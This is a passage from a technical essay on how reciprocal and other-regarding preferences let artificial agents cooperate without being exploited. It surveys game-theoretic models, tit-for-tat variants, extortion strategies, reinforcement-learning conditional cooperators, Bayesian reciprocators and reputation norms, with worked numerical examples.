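where coefficients run from 0 up to 1 and $\lambda$ may exceed 1. The agent now compares its partner with itself. Toward a selfish partner the weight is $a_i(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is negative if $\lambda$ is above 1. An agent with $a_i = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 2$, for example, has a weight of 0.2 on its own kind and −0.2 on selfish agents.

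Sethi and Somanathan show that such agents can invade a selfish population in a class of games where each agent's payoff depends on its own action and on the total of everyone's actions. The shared server from the externality game (with $\kappa = -0.5$ and $m = 1$) shows how this can happen. If agents can see each other's types, they earn the following payoffs.

| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Total |
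|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.3200 |
| Reciprocal and selfish | 0.1607 | 0.1558 | 0.3165 |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 0.1627 | 0.1627 | 0.3254 |

A rare reciprocal agent meets almost only selfish partners, and its spite raises its own payoff because the partner cuts back, as happens with unconditional spite. The pair's combined payoff falls from 0.3200 to 0.3165, which is why Sethi and Somanathan find that reciprocal preferences reduce efficiency while they are rare. As reciprocal agents become common, they mostly meet each other and hold back, and their combined payoff rises above what selfish agents achieve. Unconditional spite, by contrast, leaves each agent with a payoff of 0.1563.

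Spite doesn't help a newcomer in every game. With $\kappa = 0.5$, where effort benefits both sides, a selfish partner responds to the reciprocal agent's spite by working less. The reciprocal agent gets 0.4404, less than the 0.4444 a selfish agent gets against another. Reciprocal agents still do well with each other, so they can spread once they make up about 13% of the population, but not when there are only a few of them.

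Noeske keeps each agent's altruism or spite fixed and lets selection act only on how strongly it reciprocates. As with unconditional concern, players end up putting positive weight on each other's payoffs when one player's effort encourages the other's, and negative weight when it discourages the other's. A naturally spiteful agent may therefore behave kindly if its partner is altruistic enough and the game rewards kindness.

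### Responding to intentions or results

Suppose a partner means to return an agent's help, but its server fails. Levine's agent keeps the same concern weight if it knows about the failure, because it learns nothing about the partner's character from an accident. Other utility functions depend on the partner's intentions or on how much each side ends up with.

Matthew Rabin proposed a model based on intentions in 1993. In simplified notation, the utility that Noeske gives for it is

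$$U_i = \pi_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is how kind the agent is to its partner and $\tilde f_j$ is how kind it believes the partner is being in return. If the partner seems kind, $\tilde f_j$ is positive and the agent gains utility by being kind. If the partner seems unkind, the agent gains by being unkind. Rabin measures kindness by comparing what a player gives the other side with the midpoint of what it could have given. In the donation game helping scores +1/2 and refusing scores −1/2.

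An agent that expects help then gains 1/2 in utility from the kindness term by helping but loses $c$, so it refuses when $c = 1$. If the payoffs were $c = 0.4$ and $b = 1.2$, it would help when it expected its partner to help and refuse when it expected its partner to refuse. The kindness scores don't grow with the payoffs, so Rabin's agent reciprocates only when the stakes are small. A program that can only cooperate gets a kindness score of zero because it had no alternative, so Rabin's agent treats it as a selfish agent would.

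Rabin's agent must form a belief about what its partner expects it to do, since the same act can be kind or unkind depending on what the partner expects in return. Noeske considers such models hard to apply, partly because of these layered beliefs and partly because they often have many equilibria. Levine objects that no obvious standard of fairness applies to all games, so the players in his model care about whether their opponents are nice people.

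Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) leave out both character and intentions. Their agent dislikes unequal results:

$$U_i = \pi_i - \alpha\max(\pi_j - \pi_i, 0) - \beta\max(\pi_i - \pi_j, 0)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the agent minds having less than its partner and $\beta$ how much it minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is below 1 and no larger than $\alpha$. The agent acts as though it had a concern weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ when it is ahead and a spiteful weight of $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ when it is behind.

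In the donation game, such an agent never helps a partner it expects to refuse, because it would lose 1 and fall behind by 4. If it expects help, it can get 2 by helping or $3 - 4\beta$ by refusing, so it helps when $\beta$ is above one quarter. It reciprocates without knowing anything about its partner's character, though it must predict what the partner will do.

This protection disappears when the agent starts out richer. Suppose it has 10 units, its selfish partner has none, and $\beta = 0.3$. Each act of help takes 1 unit from the agent and gives the partner 3, which narrows the gap by 4. The agent values that narrowing at 1.2, more than the 1 unit it gives up. It helps twice and stops at 8 units against 6, since helping again would put it behind. The partner gains 6 and gives nothing back. An agent that responds to unequal results will help any partner that is poor, including one that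 wasted its resources. It will also resent the partner whose server failed, since that partner is ahead, whatever the reason.

### When partners can't see each other's types

Levine's formula and that of Sethi and Somanathan both require an agent to know its partner's coefficient, or at least have a good estimate of it. According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt showed in 1998 that conditional cooperators can't survive under random matching if types are unobservable, because they can't adjust their behaviour to their partner.

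Consider a population made up of selfish agents and Levine agents with $a_i = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. If a Levine agent can't tell which kind it has met, it averages its weights for the two kinds, 0.40 for Levine agents and 0.27 for selfish ones, according to their shares of the population. When more than half the population are Levine agents, this average is above one third, so they help everyone, and selfish agents earn 1 more per encounter than they do. If developers copy the higher earners, selfish agents spread until they make up half the population. The Levine agents then stop helping anyone, and everyone gets 0.

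Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, who found that only efficient behaviour can be stable when preferences are visible, also considered preferences that are partly or wholly hidden. In their 2007 model, as Tu and Juang (2018) recount in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, players see an opponent's preferences with probability $p$, and otherwise know only how common each kind is. If players never see preferences, stable behaviour has to be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, as it would be among selfish agents. For outcomes in which players don't randomise, this still holds when $p$ is close to 0, and stable behaviour must still be efficient when $p$ is close to 1.

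Even slight visibility can make mutual defection unstable, though. Tu and Juang give a prisoner's dilemma where this happens for every $p$ above zero. To see why, suppose a few agents in the donation game help only when they recognise one of their own kind. They get 0 against selfish agents, just as selfish agents do, but average $2p$ against each other.

This calculation assumes that reciprocators sometimes fail to recognise each other but never mistake a selfish agent for a reciprocator. The result changes if they do. If reciprocators recognise each other half the time and wrongly help 5% of selfish agents, a lone reciprocator earns less than the selfish agents around it, and reciprocators gain an advantage only once they make up about 6% of the population. Tu and Juang cite Pardo's finding that outcomes like mutual defection become stable again when signals about preferences are noisy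 enough. A selfish agent has a reason to add to this noise by faking its preferences, unless partners can read its program.

The link between visibility and efficiency is also weaker if the players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. Tu and Juang find that an outcome can then be stable under nearly perfect observability even though another would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Their result rules out only outcomes that could be improved for everyone at once.

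### Choosing partners

So far the agents have had to deal with whoever they met, but *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* lets them leave for another partner. Two agents can agree on how to play, and they can flip a coin to decide who takes which role. Nothing forces them to keep the agreement, so it has to be in each agent's interest to do its part. An outcome is stable if everyone is in such an agreement and no two agents would both be better off leaving their partners for each other. In the August 2026 version, a preference type is called evolutionarily dominant if it earns at least as much material payoff as any competing type in every stable outcome, however common either type is.

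An efficient agent, which maximises the sum of both payoffs, fails this test because it doesn't care how the sum is divided. In one example, two agents earn the most together, 10 units, when they take different roles and one earns 8 and the other 2. The efficient agent's utility is 10 in either role, so some efficient agents can end up earning 2, with partners of another type earning 8, and have no reason to leave. The efficient type then averages less than 5 units and the partners' type more than 5.

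Selfish agents have the opposite problem in this example. Each prefers the well-paid role whatever its partner does, so both choose it and get only 3 each.

The paper describes two types that avoid both problems in every game it considers. Its "morally constrained selfish" type has the utility

$$U_i = \begin{cases}\pi_i & \text{if the joint payoff is as high as possible}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

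All material payoffs in the model are positive, so this agent would rather have any share of the highest joint payoff than waste some of it. Beyond that, it cares only about its own payoff. If two such agents are stuck earning 2 units each, they can leave, work together and flip a coin for the roles, which gives each an average of 5. Since no pair can earn more than 10, no other type can average more than 5 while these agents average at least 5.

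The "parochial efficient" type cares about whom it is with:

$$U_i = \begin{cases}\pi_i + \pi_j & \text{if the partner is the same type}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is an extreme form of conditional concern. The agent gives full weight to the payoff of a partner of its own type, and gets no utility even from its own payoff when it works with anyone else. Such agents seek each other out and then maximise their joint payoff. They still don't mind taking the role that pays 2, but the other 8 units go to an agent of the same type, so the type averages 5 per agent.

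When types are hidden, only the parochial efficient type is still sure to do well. Agents in this version see labels that may say something about a partner's type without settling it. In another of the paper's examples, the well-paid role pays 4 and the other pays 2. Some morally constrained selfish agents are in the role that pays 2. Two of them would each average 3 if they left and flipped a coin for the roles, but a prospective partner with the right label may be an impostor that always takes the well-paid role. If the coin gives the agent that role too, they waste payoff and the agent's utility is 0. If it gives the agent the other role, its utility is 2. An impostor is therefore worth 1 on average. If a fraction $q$ of the agents with this label are genuine, leaving is worth

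$$3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q,$$

which is less than the 2 it already has whenever $q$ is below one half. The agent stays where it is, and its type earns less than the impostors' type.

A parochial efficient agent in the same position has a utility of 0, because its partner is of another type. Leaving is worth $6q$, which is positive however small $q$ is, so impostors can't deter the agent from looking for its own kind. In any stable outcome, partners therefore carry the same label, and agents whose label might belong to a parochial efficient agent earn the highest joint payoff.

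The theorem depends on agents being able to search for new partners without loss or friction. A parochial efficient agent will leave a partner for the slightest chance of finding its own kind. If searching reduced payoffs, this could leave the agent much worse off, but the model compares payoffs only after everyone has stopped changing partners. The type's success is also not evidence about whether it is right to favour one's own kind.

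Concern can be stable without favouring one's own kind. In the paper's example, the population is split evenly between two visible types, and each type cares only about the other. Every agent pairs with someone of the other type, both cooperate, and no newcomer earns more than they do. If one type becomes too common, its surplus members have to pair with each other, defect and earn less, which pushes the population back toward an even split.

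### Like meeting like

The "Kantian" concern mentioned earlier can sustain cooperation even if agents cannot see each other's types or choose their partners. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) derives the strength of this concern from an index of assortativity, $\sigma$, which is the probability, beyond chance, that a rare newcomer meets another of its own type. The index is zero when pairs form at random and one half between siblings, for a trait that runs in families.

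They call an agent with this concern *homo moralis*. If $\pi(x, y)$ is the payoff from playing $x$ against a partner who plays $y$, this agent's utility is

$$U(x, y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x, y) + k\,\pi(x, x).$$

The second term is what the agent would get if its partner made the same choice. $k$ is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with $k = 0$ is selfish, and one with $k = 1$ always does what would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull prove that, under certain technical conditions, the stable degree of morality equals $\sigma$.

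In the donation game, helping lowers the agent's own payoff by $c$ and raises by $b - c$ the payoff it would get if both made the same choice. Its utility changes by $-(1-k)c + k(b-c)$, or $kb - c$, so it helps when $k$ is above $c/b$. If $k$ equals $\sigma$, $b$ is 3 and $c$ is 1, agents help when $\sigma$ is above one third. A rare selfish newcomer among agents that help meets a helper with probability $1-\sigma$ and earns $3(1-\sigma)$ on average. The helpers earn 2, so the newcomer does worse exactly when $\sigma$ is above one third.

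In other games the change is more gradual. Alger and Weibull describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Agents always defect if $k$ is one quarter or less and always cooperate if it is two thirds or more. For values in between, they cooperate some of the time.

*Homo moralis* has the same threshold in the donation game as an agent with an unconditional concern weight of $k$, but the two can behave differently in other games. Suppose two programs earn 2 each if both use a new file format, 1 each if both use an old one, and nothing if their formats differ. A full altruist whose partner uses the old format will use it too. *Homo moralis* with $k = 1$ chooses the new format anyway, because that would be best if both did it, so both programs get nothing.

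The agent's utility doesn't depend on who its partner is, so in the donation game it helps every selfish agent it meets and loses 1 each time. It is protected only if it rarely meets selfish agents. Copies of one program might often meet each other, for instance if one firm uses them throughout its business, but an agent that trades with strangers on an open market can't count on meeting few selfish agents.

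### When reciprocators compete

A reciprocal agent may do well against selfish agents but have trouble with other reciprocal agents. Sethi and Somanathan showed that many kinds of reciprocal preferences can survive evolutionary pressure but conjectured that fewer would survive competition with each other. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) examined this conjecture in simulations. Agents raced for the "moral high ground", each becoming more altruistic than its rivals, and the more altruistic agents exploited the less altruistic ones.

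Under Sethi and Somanathan's formula, even altruists can exploit a partner, because each agent compares its partner's altruism with its own. The table uses $\lambda = 1.2$ and two reciprocal types, with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.95. It gives the weight each type places on different partners in the donation game, where agents help if the weight is above 0.33.

| Agent's coefficient | Toward a selfish partner | Toward a partner with 0.75 | Toward a partner with 0.95 |
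|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Both types help their own kind and refuse to help selfish agents. When the two types meet, the agent with a coefficient of 0.75 helps because its partner is more altruistic than it is. The agent with 0.95 doesn't help, because its partner is less altruistic than it is. The agent with 0.95 gets 3 and its partner gets −1. In a population of agents with 0.75, who earn 2 from each other, a newcomer with 0.95 earns 3 in almost every encounter. It therefore spreads, although it doesn't help any of its partners until it meets its own kind.

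## Judging a partner by its conduct

An agent has to know how altruistic its partner is to use Levine's formula, and a selfish partner has a reason to mislead it. The partner's past actions are better evidence than its claims, because helping means giving up some of its own payoff. The simplest reciprocity checks use only these past actions.

### Repeated play

Suppose two agents play the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ over and over, and after each round there is a chance $\delta$ that they play another. One of them uses tit-for-tat and so copies its partner's last move. Whenever a selfish partner helps, it gives up $c$ now and gets $b$ in the next round, if there is one. Helping therefore pays when

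$$\delta b \ge c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

In the example, the chance of another round, $\delta$, only has to be one third, or 1.5 rounds on average. The same ratio was the threshold for an agent with a concern weight to help in a single game. A selfish agent facing tit-for-tat therefore acts as though it had a concern weight of $\delta$, although it is only protecting its own future payoff.

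Tit-for-tat risks little, since it loses only $c$ to a constant defector, however long they play.

The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both agents always defect, neither gains by starting to help on its own. Cooperation also fails if two selfish agents know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to help in that round, so helping in the round before brings no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tit-for-tat also can't keep out unconditional cooperators, because the two kinds behave identically toward each other. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

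### Mistakes and forgiveness

Suppose both agents use tit-for-tat and a fault stops one of them from helping. In the next round each copies the other's last move, so the agent that had the fault helps and its partner refuses. They then swap roles every round. Each agent alternates between getting 3 and −1, an average of 1 per round instead of the 2 it got before the fault. A second mistake can lead both agents to help again or both to keep refusing. If both are equally prone to mistakes and play for long enough, they help only half the time, however rare the mistakes are.

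Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving. It always returns help, and after a refusal it still helps with probability $g$. A partner that helps now therefore raises its chance of getting help next time from $g$ to 1. If another round is practically certain, this is worth $(1-g)b$, so the partner has a reason to help as long as

$$(1-g)\,b \ge c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g \le 1 - \frac{c}{b}.$$

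With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the limit is two thirds. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues use this rate (as 0.66) for generous tit-for-tat in the computer tournaments in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. The table shows the effect of different rates after the first round. A partner that always helps earns 2 per round in every case.

| Forgiveness rate | Agent's loss per round to a constant defector | Defector's gain per round | Average number of retaliations after one mistake |
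|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 0 | 0 | No end |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 (unconditional cooperator) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

At a rate of two thirds, a constant defector earns exactly as much as a cooperator. To give partners a reason to cooperate, a designer has to choose a lower rate and accept somewhat longer feuds.

### When forgiveness drifts

A population of cooperating agents can become too forgiving without anyone noticing. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game in which each of two players can transfer any part of an endowment to the other, who receives double. A strategy consists of a first transfer and a rule for how much to send in reply to each amount received. "Escalating" strategies send back more than they got, where they can, and "de-escalating" ones send back less. "Ambiguous" reciprocity answers small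 transfers with larger ones and large transfers with smaller ones.

Suppose each player has 10 units per round. An escalating strategy answers a transfer of $x$ with $4 + 0.6x$, and a more lenient one answers with $8 + 0.2x$. Both answer 10 with 10, so if everyone starts at 10, the strategies look the same and everyone earns 20 per round. An ambiguous newcomer that answers with $2 + 0.6x$ eventually earns about 19.4 per round against the escalating strategy, so it can't spread. Against the lenient strategy it earns about 21.4, so it can spread. When the newcomer gives one unit less, it keeps that unit but loses twice the amount by which its partner's reply falls. To deter this, the reply has to fall by at least half a unit, which is the forgiveness limit for $c/b = 1/2$.

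Efferson and colleagues found that when they excluded ambiguous strategies, cooperative reciprocity evolved and lasted under a wide range of conditions. When they included ambiguous strategies, cooperative strategies often spread but never lasted. Escalating strategies became common and drifted, because selection between degrees of escalation is weak when everyone gives a lot. Ambiguous strategies then invaded, and de-escalating ones displaced them. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made little or no difference, and cooperation stayed very low even when transfers were quadrupled instead of doubled.

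Competition between groups, combined with repeated play within them, stabilised cooperation among members of the same group. Toward outsiders, the strategies that evolved were reciprocal but uncooperative, and participants in an experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way.

These simulations are about how human cooperation evolved, and a developer can hold an agent's way of replying constant. But developers who keep adjusting agents that mostly meet other cooperative agents face the same risk of drift. They won't be able to tell from ordinary earnings that their agents have become too lenient, so they would have to test the agents against partners that give less than they get.

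### Extortion

A partner can also exploit an agent that adapts to it, even if the partner never refuses outright to cooperate. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated social dilemma can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. A player with an extortion strategy uses this relation to get a fixed multiple of its partner's payoff.

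The tournaments of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues include a strategy of this kind, Extort2. It refuses to help in the first round. After that, it helps with probability 0.85 if both players helped in the last round, 0.5 if only it helped, 0.35 if only its partner helped, and 0 if neither did. For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the unrounded probabilities give it twice its partner's payoff.

| How often the partner helps | How often the extortioner helps | Partner's payoff per round | Extortioner's payoff per round |
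|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time, at random | 36% | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Always | 71% | 1.14 | 2.29 |

The more a partner helps, the more it gets, so one that learns by trial and error ends up always helping. It then gets 1.14, well below the 2 that each side gets from full cooperation. This isn't exploitation in the sense used here, since the partner would get 0 if neither side helped.

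Tit-for-tat doesn't give in to an extortioner. The number of times it refuses never differs from its partner's by more than one, so in the long run the two payoffs must be equal. Equal payoffs can fit the extortioner's two-to-one ratio only if both are zero. Two extortioners also get nothing from each other, for a similar reason. Refusing an extortioner therefore means giving up 1.14 per round, which is worthwhile only if the extortioner eventually gives way. If it is a fixed program, holding out just lowers the agent's payoff.

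### Tit-for-tat without labelled moves

In most real tasks, whether an agent's move is cooperative depends on what it leads to many steps later, so a partner playing tit-for-tat has no obvious move to copy. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) extends tit-for-tat to Markov games, in which the players' moves affect both their rewards and the situation they face next.

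1. Before meeting any partner, the agent learns two policies (rules for choosing a move in each situation) by playing against a copy of itself. For the selfish policy, each copy receives its own reward. For the cooperative policy, each receives the sum of both rewards, which amounts to a concern weight of one.
2. When it meets a partner, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. If the partner makes a different move from the one this policy recommends, the agent simulates the game from both moves, assuming that both sides cooperate afterwards. It adds the difference in the partner's reward to a running account of what the partner has gained by defecting.
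3. When the account passes a threshold, the agent simulates how long it would have to play the selfish policy for the partner to lose more than it gained, by a chosen margin.
4. It plays the selfish policy for that long, clears the account and goes back to cooperating.

In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a partner that refuses to help once gains 1. It loses 2 in a round without help, so one round of punishment is enough to make refusing unprofitable.

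Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating, provided that mutual cooperation is sufficiently better for the partner than mutual defection. The difference must exceed the largest gain from a single defection, divided by the discount factor $\delta$ (the weight of the next step relative to the present one). In the donation game, this condition reduces to $\delta > c/b$, the condition for ordinary tit-for-tat.

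The agent cooperates again after each punishment, whatever its partner did during it. This prevents endless retaliation, but a constant defector gains each time the agent resumes cooperation. With punishments of one round, the agent helps such a partner in every second round of the donation game, while tit-for-tat helps it only once. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

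The tit-for-tat agent was tested in two games. In Coins, two players move around a small grid and get 1 point for each coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Two copies of the tit-for-tat agent averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for pure cooperators and 2 for selfishly trained agents. Against a defector, the tit-for-tat agent got 16 points less than a second defector would have, while a pure cooperator got 58 less. A partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting when it played with the tit-for-tat agent, but 41 points less when it played with a pure cooperator. The results followed the same pattern in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2.

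For comparison, Lerer and Peysakhovich included an agent that defects forever once its partner makes any move that the cooperative policy wouldn't have made. It averaged 2 points against itself in Coins, no better than the selfish agents, because separately trained cooperators rarely make exactly the same moves. Measuring how much the partner gains from a deviation avoids punishing harmless differences in style.

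They also trained a new selfish agent in Coins against a fixed opponent. It learned to take every coin if the opponent was a pure cooperator, and to cooperate if the opponent was the tit-for-tat agent. (They couldn't get this kind of training to work reliably in Pong.)

To judge its partner this way, the agent has to see every move the partner makes and predict what each move leads to, using either a simulator or a learned estimate of future rewards. It also has to know what counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich define this as maximising the total reward and assume that any two ways of doing so are compatible. If there are several incompatible ways to cooperate, or several ways to divide the gains, the agent could punish a partner that was trying to cooperate in a different way.

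### Judging by results

An agent that can't see its partner's moves can still see its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose an agent that cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and plays the selfish policy otherwise. The threshold is

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD},$$

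where $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's average reward when both sides cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when only it cooperates, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient it is.

For the donation game with $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7$. A partner that refuses in fewer than one round in ten keeps the agent's average above this threshold, so the leniency $\alpha$ is also the share of rounds in which the partner can cheat without consequence.

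Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, both sides get the payoff of full cooperation if the partner always cooperates, and that a partner who keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold gets no more than it would from mutual defection. After a period of low reward for the agent, the partner can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

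The proofs don't cover two agents that both use the rule. Suppose a fault makes one of them refuse in the first round of the donation game. The other refuses in the second round, both then have an average of 1, and both refuse from then on. If the fault instead comes after twenty rounds of mutual help, it only lowers the other agent's average to 1.86, so that agent doesn't react. The practical version of the rule allows for some bad luck by computing a separate threshold for each step from the less fortunate of many simulated cooperative games.

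The main test was a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it, but if left alone it swims across the lake, matures and is worth 3 to the other agent, so leaving young fish is much like helping in the donation game. The threshold agents cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from taking full advantage of them.

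Peysakhovich and Lerer then compared both methods in Pong, where an agent can see everything. In a "risky" version, an agent that concedes a point has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

| Game and method | Average payoff against a copy of itself | Payoff against a defector, relative to a defector's | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
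|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, running account | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Pong, reward threshold | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Risky Pong, running account | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Risky Pong, reward threshold | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

In ordinary Pong the threshold rule did at least as well as the running account, with far less computation. In risky Pong it failed, because nine out of ten points scored against the agent had no effect on its rewards. Games of 1,000 steps were too short for the rule to detect defection reliably, so a partner could gain by defecting.

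An agent using the threshold rule also blames its partner for accidents. If the partner's server fails while it is trying to help, the agent sees only that its own reward has dropped. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that people make a similar mistake. In one experiment, one person chose between a die that would probably split some money fairly and one that probably wouldn't, and the other person's reaction depended heavily on how the die landed. They conclude that a good agent will need to consider both a partner's choices and their results. They also note that their rule doesn't generally protect against a partner that wants to destroy value and doesn't care about its own payoff.

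### Estimating how much a partner cares

An agent can also estimate its partner's concern weight from the partner's conduct and respond to that estimate. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini study two agents that face a new, randomly generated game in every round, so neither can copy the other's last move. Each agent sets its own concern weight 0.1 above its estimate of its partner's, keeping the result between 0 and 1.

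The extra 0.1 starts the cooperation. Two agents that begin at zero can each notice that the other is slightly generous and become a little more generous in return, until both reach full concern. If the partner stays selfish, the agent stays at about 0.1 and gives up at most 10 cents for each dollar the partner gains. Agents need a variety of games to detect such slight generosity. In a donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, an agent with a weight of 0.1 refuses, just as an agent with a weight of 0 does, so its partner can't detect its generosity. Many random games will include some where a tiny sacrifice produces a large benefit, and an agent's choices in those games reveal even a small weight.

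To make the estimate, the agent keeps 400 guesses about its partner. Each guess specifies the partner's concern weight, what the partner thinks the agent's weight is, and how the partner chooses among equilibria. After every move, the agent gives more credence to the guesses under which that move was likely. When it is relying on too few guesses, it draws a new set close to the ones that have predicted the partner's moves well.

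Damer and Gini tested this against partners whose weights changed at random, in games with 16 possible moves. Even when the weights drifted a lot between games, the agent predicted moves about as well as if it had identified the right move 55% of the time. It had more trouble with sudden changes, and couldn't learn anything useful when the partner's weight had more than a 5% chance per game of being redrawn from scratch.

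These partners changed at random rather than to deceive. A selfish partner could be generous in games where it gives up little by doing so, raise the agent's estimate, and then defect when the stakes are high. The experiments show that the agent can track a changing partner, but not how safe it is against one that knows the rule.

The "Bayesian Reciprocator" that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced in 2025 asks whether the partner's concern is itself conditional. Its utility is

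$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}\,\pi_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability it assigns to player $j$ having the same kind of utility function as itself. Its concern weight is simply this probability, so in the donation game it helps whenever the probability is above $c/b$.

The agent starts with a 50% probability that its partner is a conditional altruist and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose it divides the other 50% equally between selfish agents and unconditional altruists, and 2.5% of actions are mistakes. If the partner refuses to help in the first round, the probability falls to about 5%, and the agent stops helping. If the partner helps first, the probability rises to 66%, and a refusal in the next round only brings it back to 50%, so the agent keeps helping. The agent is more forgiving toward a partner with a good record, without a separate rule for forgiveness.

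To interpret a refusal, the agent has to consider what its partner believes. A reciprocator that refuses to help someone it takes for a defector is behaving as it should, and the agent would be wrong to judge the reciprocator selfish. Reasoning about a partner's beliefs could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having the agent work out what anyone would conclude from the events that both players have seen.

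Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran evolutionary tournaments in which players tended to copy the types that earned most. In one set, every interaction offered different ways to give to others, which varied in how much the giver had to give up. With 10 players and mistakes in 2.5% of actions, selfish agents won if each pair met only once or twice, and the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type if each pair met three or more times. With nine meetings per pair, it beat selfish agents as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes.

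This type of player also competed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 100 players, against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, Extort2 and other fixed strategies. Cooperation broke down without it once more than about 10% of actions were mistakes, but survived at two to three times that rate when it was included. It was the most common type in nearly all settings, though constant defection still won when the games were shortest and the benefit of helping was lowest.

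In these tournaments, however, the agent's list of possible types included every type it might meet, so it's unclear how well it would do against a type that isn't on the list. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a partner can't fake being a reciprocator without behaving like one. But a selfish partner only has to behave like one until defecting becomes worthwhile.

The agent also gives no weight to the payoffs of unconditional altruists, since they aren't its own kind. Once it has recognised an altruist, it accepts the altruist's help without helping in return.

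### Reputation

If agents rarely meet the same partner twice, they learn little from their own experience and have to rely on what others report. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others. The arithmetic is similar to that of repeated play. Helping a stranger is worth $c$ if it has at least a $c/b$ chance of earning the agent help from its next partner.

The Bayesian Reciprocator needs no changes to use this kind of evidence. Observation also helps it tell altruists from reciprocators, because altruists keep helping players known to be selfish. Simpler systems label each agent "good" or "bad" and use a social norm to update the label. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) compares several norms. The table gives the label an agent receives for each kind of act.

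| Norm | Refuses a bad partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Helps a good partner | Did agents learn to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | No |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | No |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Yes |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Yes |

Under image scoring and shunning, an agent that refuses to help a defector gets a bad label, just as if it had refused to help a good partner. Both successful norms treat this refusal as justified. Stern judging also labels an agent bad for helping a bad partner, while the other successful norm does not.

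Chiva Gil tested the norms on 500 agents that used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. The agents met at random, saw both labels, and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Their only reward was their own payoff, unlike agents that become reciprocal because their training reward favours it. Once enough agents had learned to help only good partners, the rest quickly learned to do the same. This took fewer agents under stern judging than under simple standing. The details of the learning algorithm also had a large effect, which may explain why earlier studies found reputation less effective.

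These early results from a doctoral project assume a central judge that sees every act and applies the norm correctly. Reputation is fragile without such a judge. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let players misperceive what others had done, selfish agents won once 7.5% of observations were wrong, although the same players could tolerate more than 20% of actions going wrong. Mistaken observations do more harm because they leave players with different opinions of the same partner, and each then regards the other's justified refusals as defections, whereas everyone sees a mistaken action in the same way. Chiva Gil plans to replace the judge with messages between agents, which could be dishonest as well as mistaken.

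A record of conduct is also useful only if it stays attached to the agent. Tit-for-tat helps every new partner once, so a defector that returns under a new name each round gets a payoff of 3 every time. An agent could refuse to help strangers until they have helped it, but two agents that did this would never start cooperating.

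## Training agents to reciprocate

The agents in Chiva Gil's experiments learned to reciprocate with no reward except their own payoff, but they relied on a judge that labelled everyone. Without such labels, selfish agents trained together usually end up refusing to help each other, even in repeated games where reciprocity would leave them better off. A developer can try to prevent this by changing the training reward, the number that an agent adjusts its behaviour to increase. This reward can differ from the agent's material payoff, and what the developer adds to it largely determines whether others can exploit the agent.

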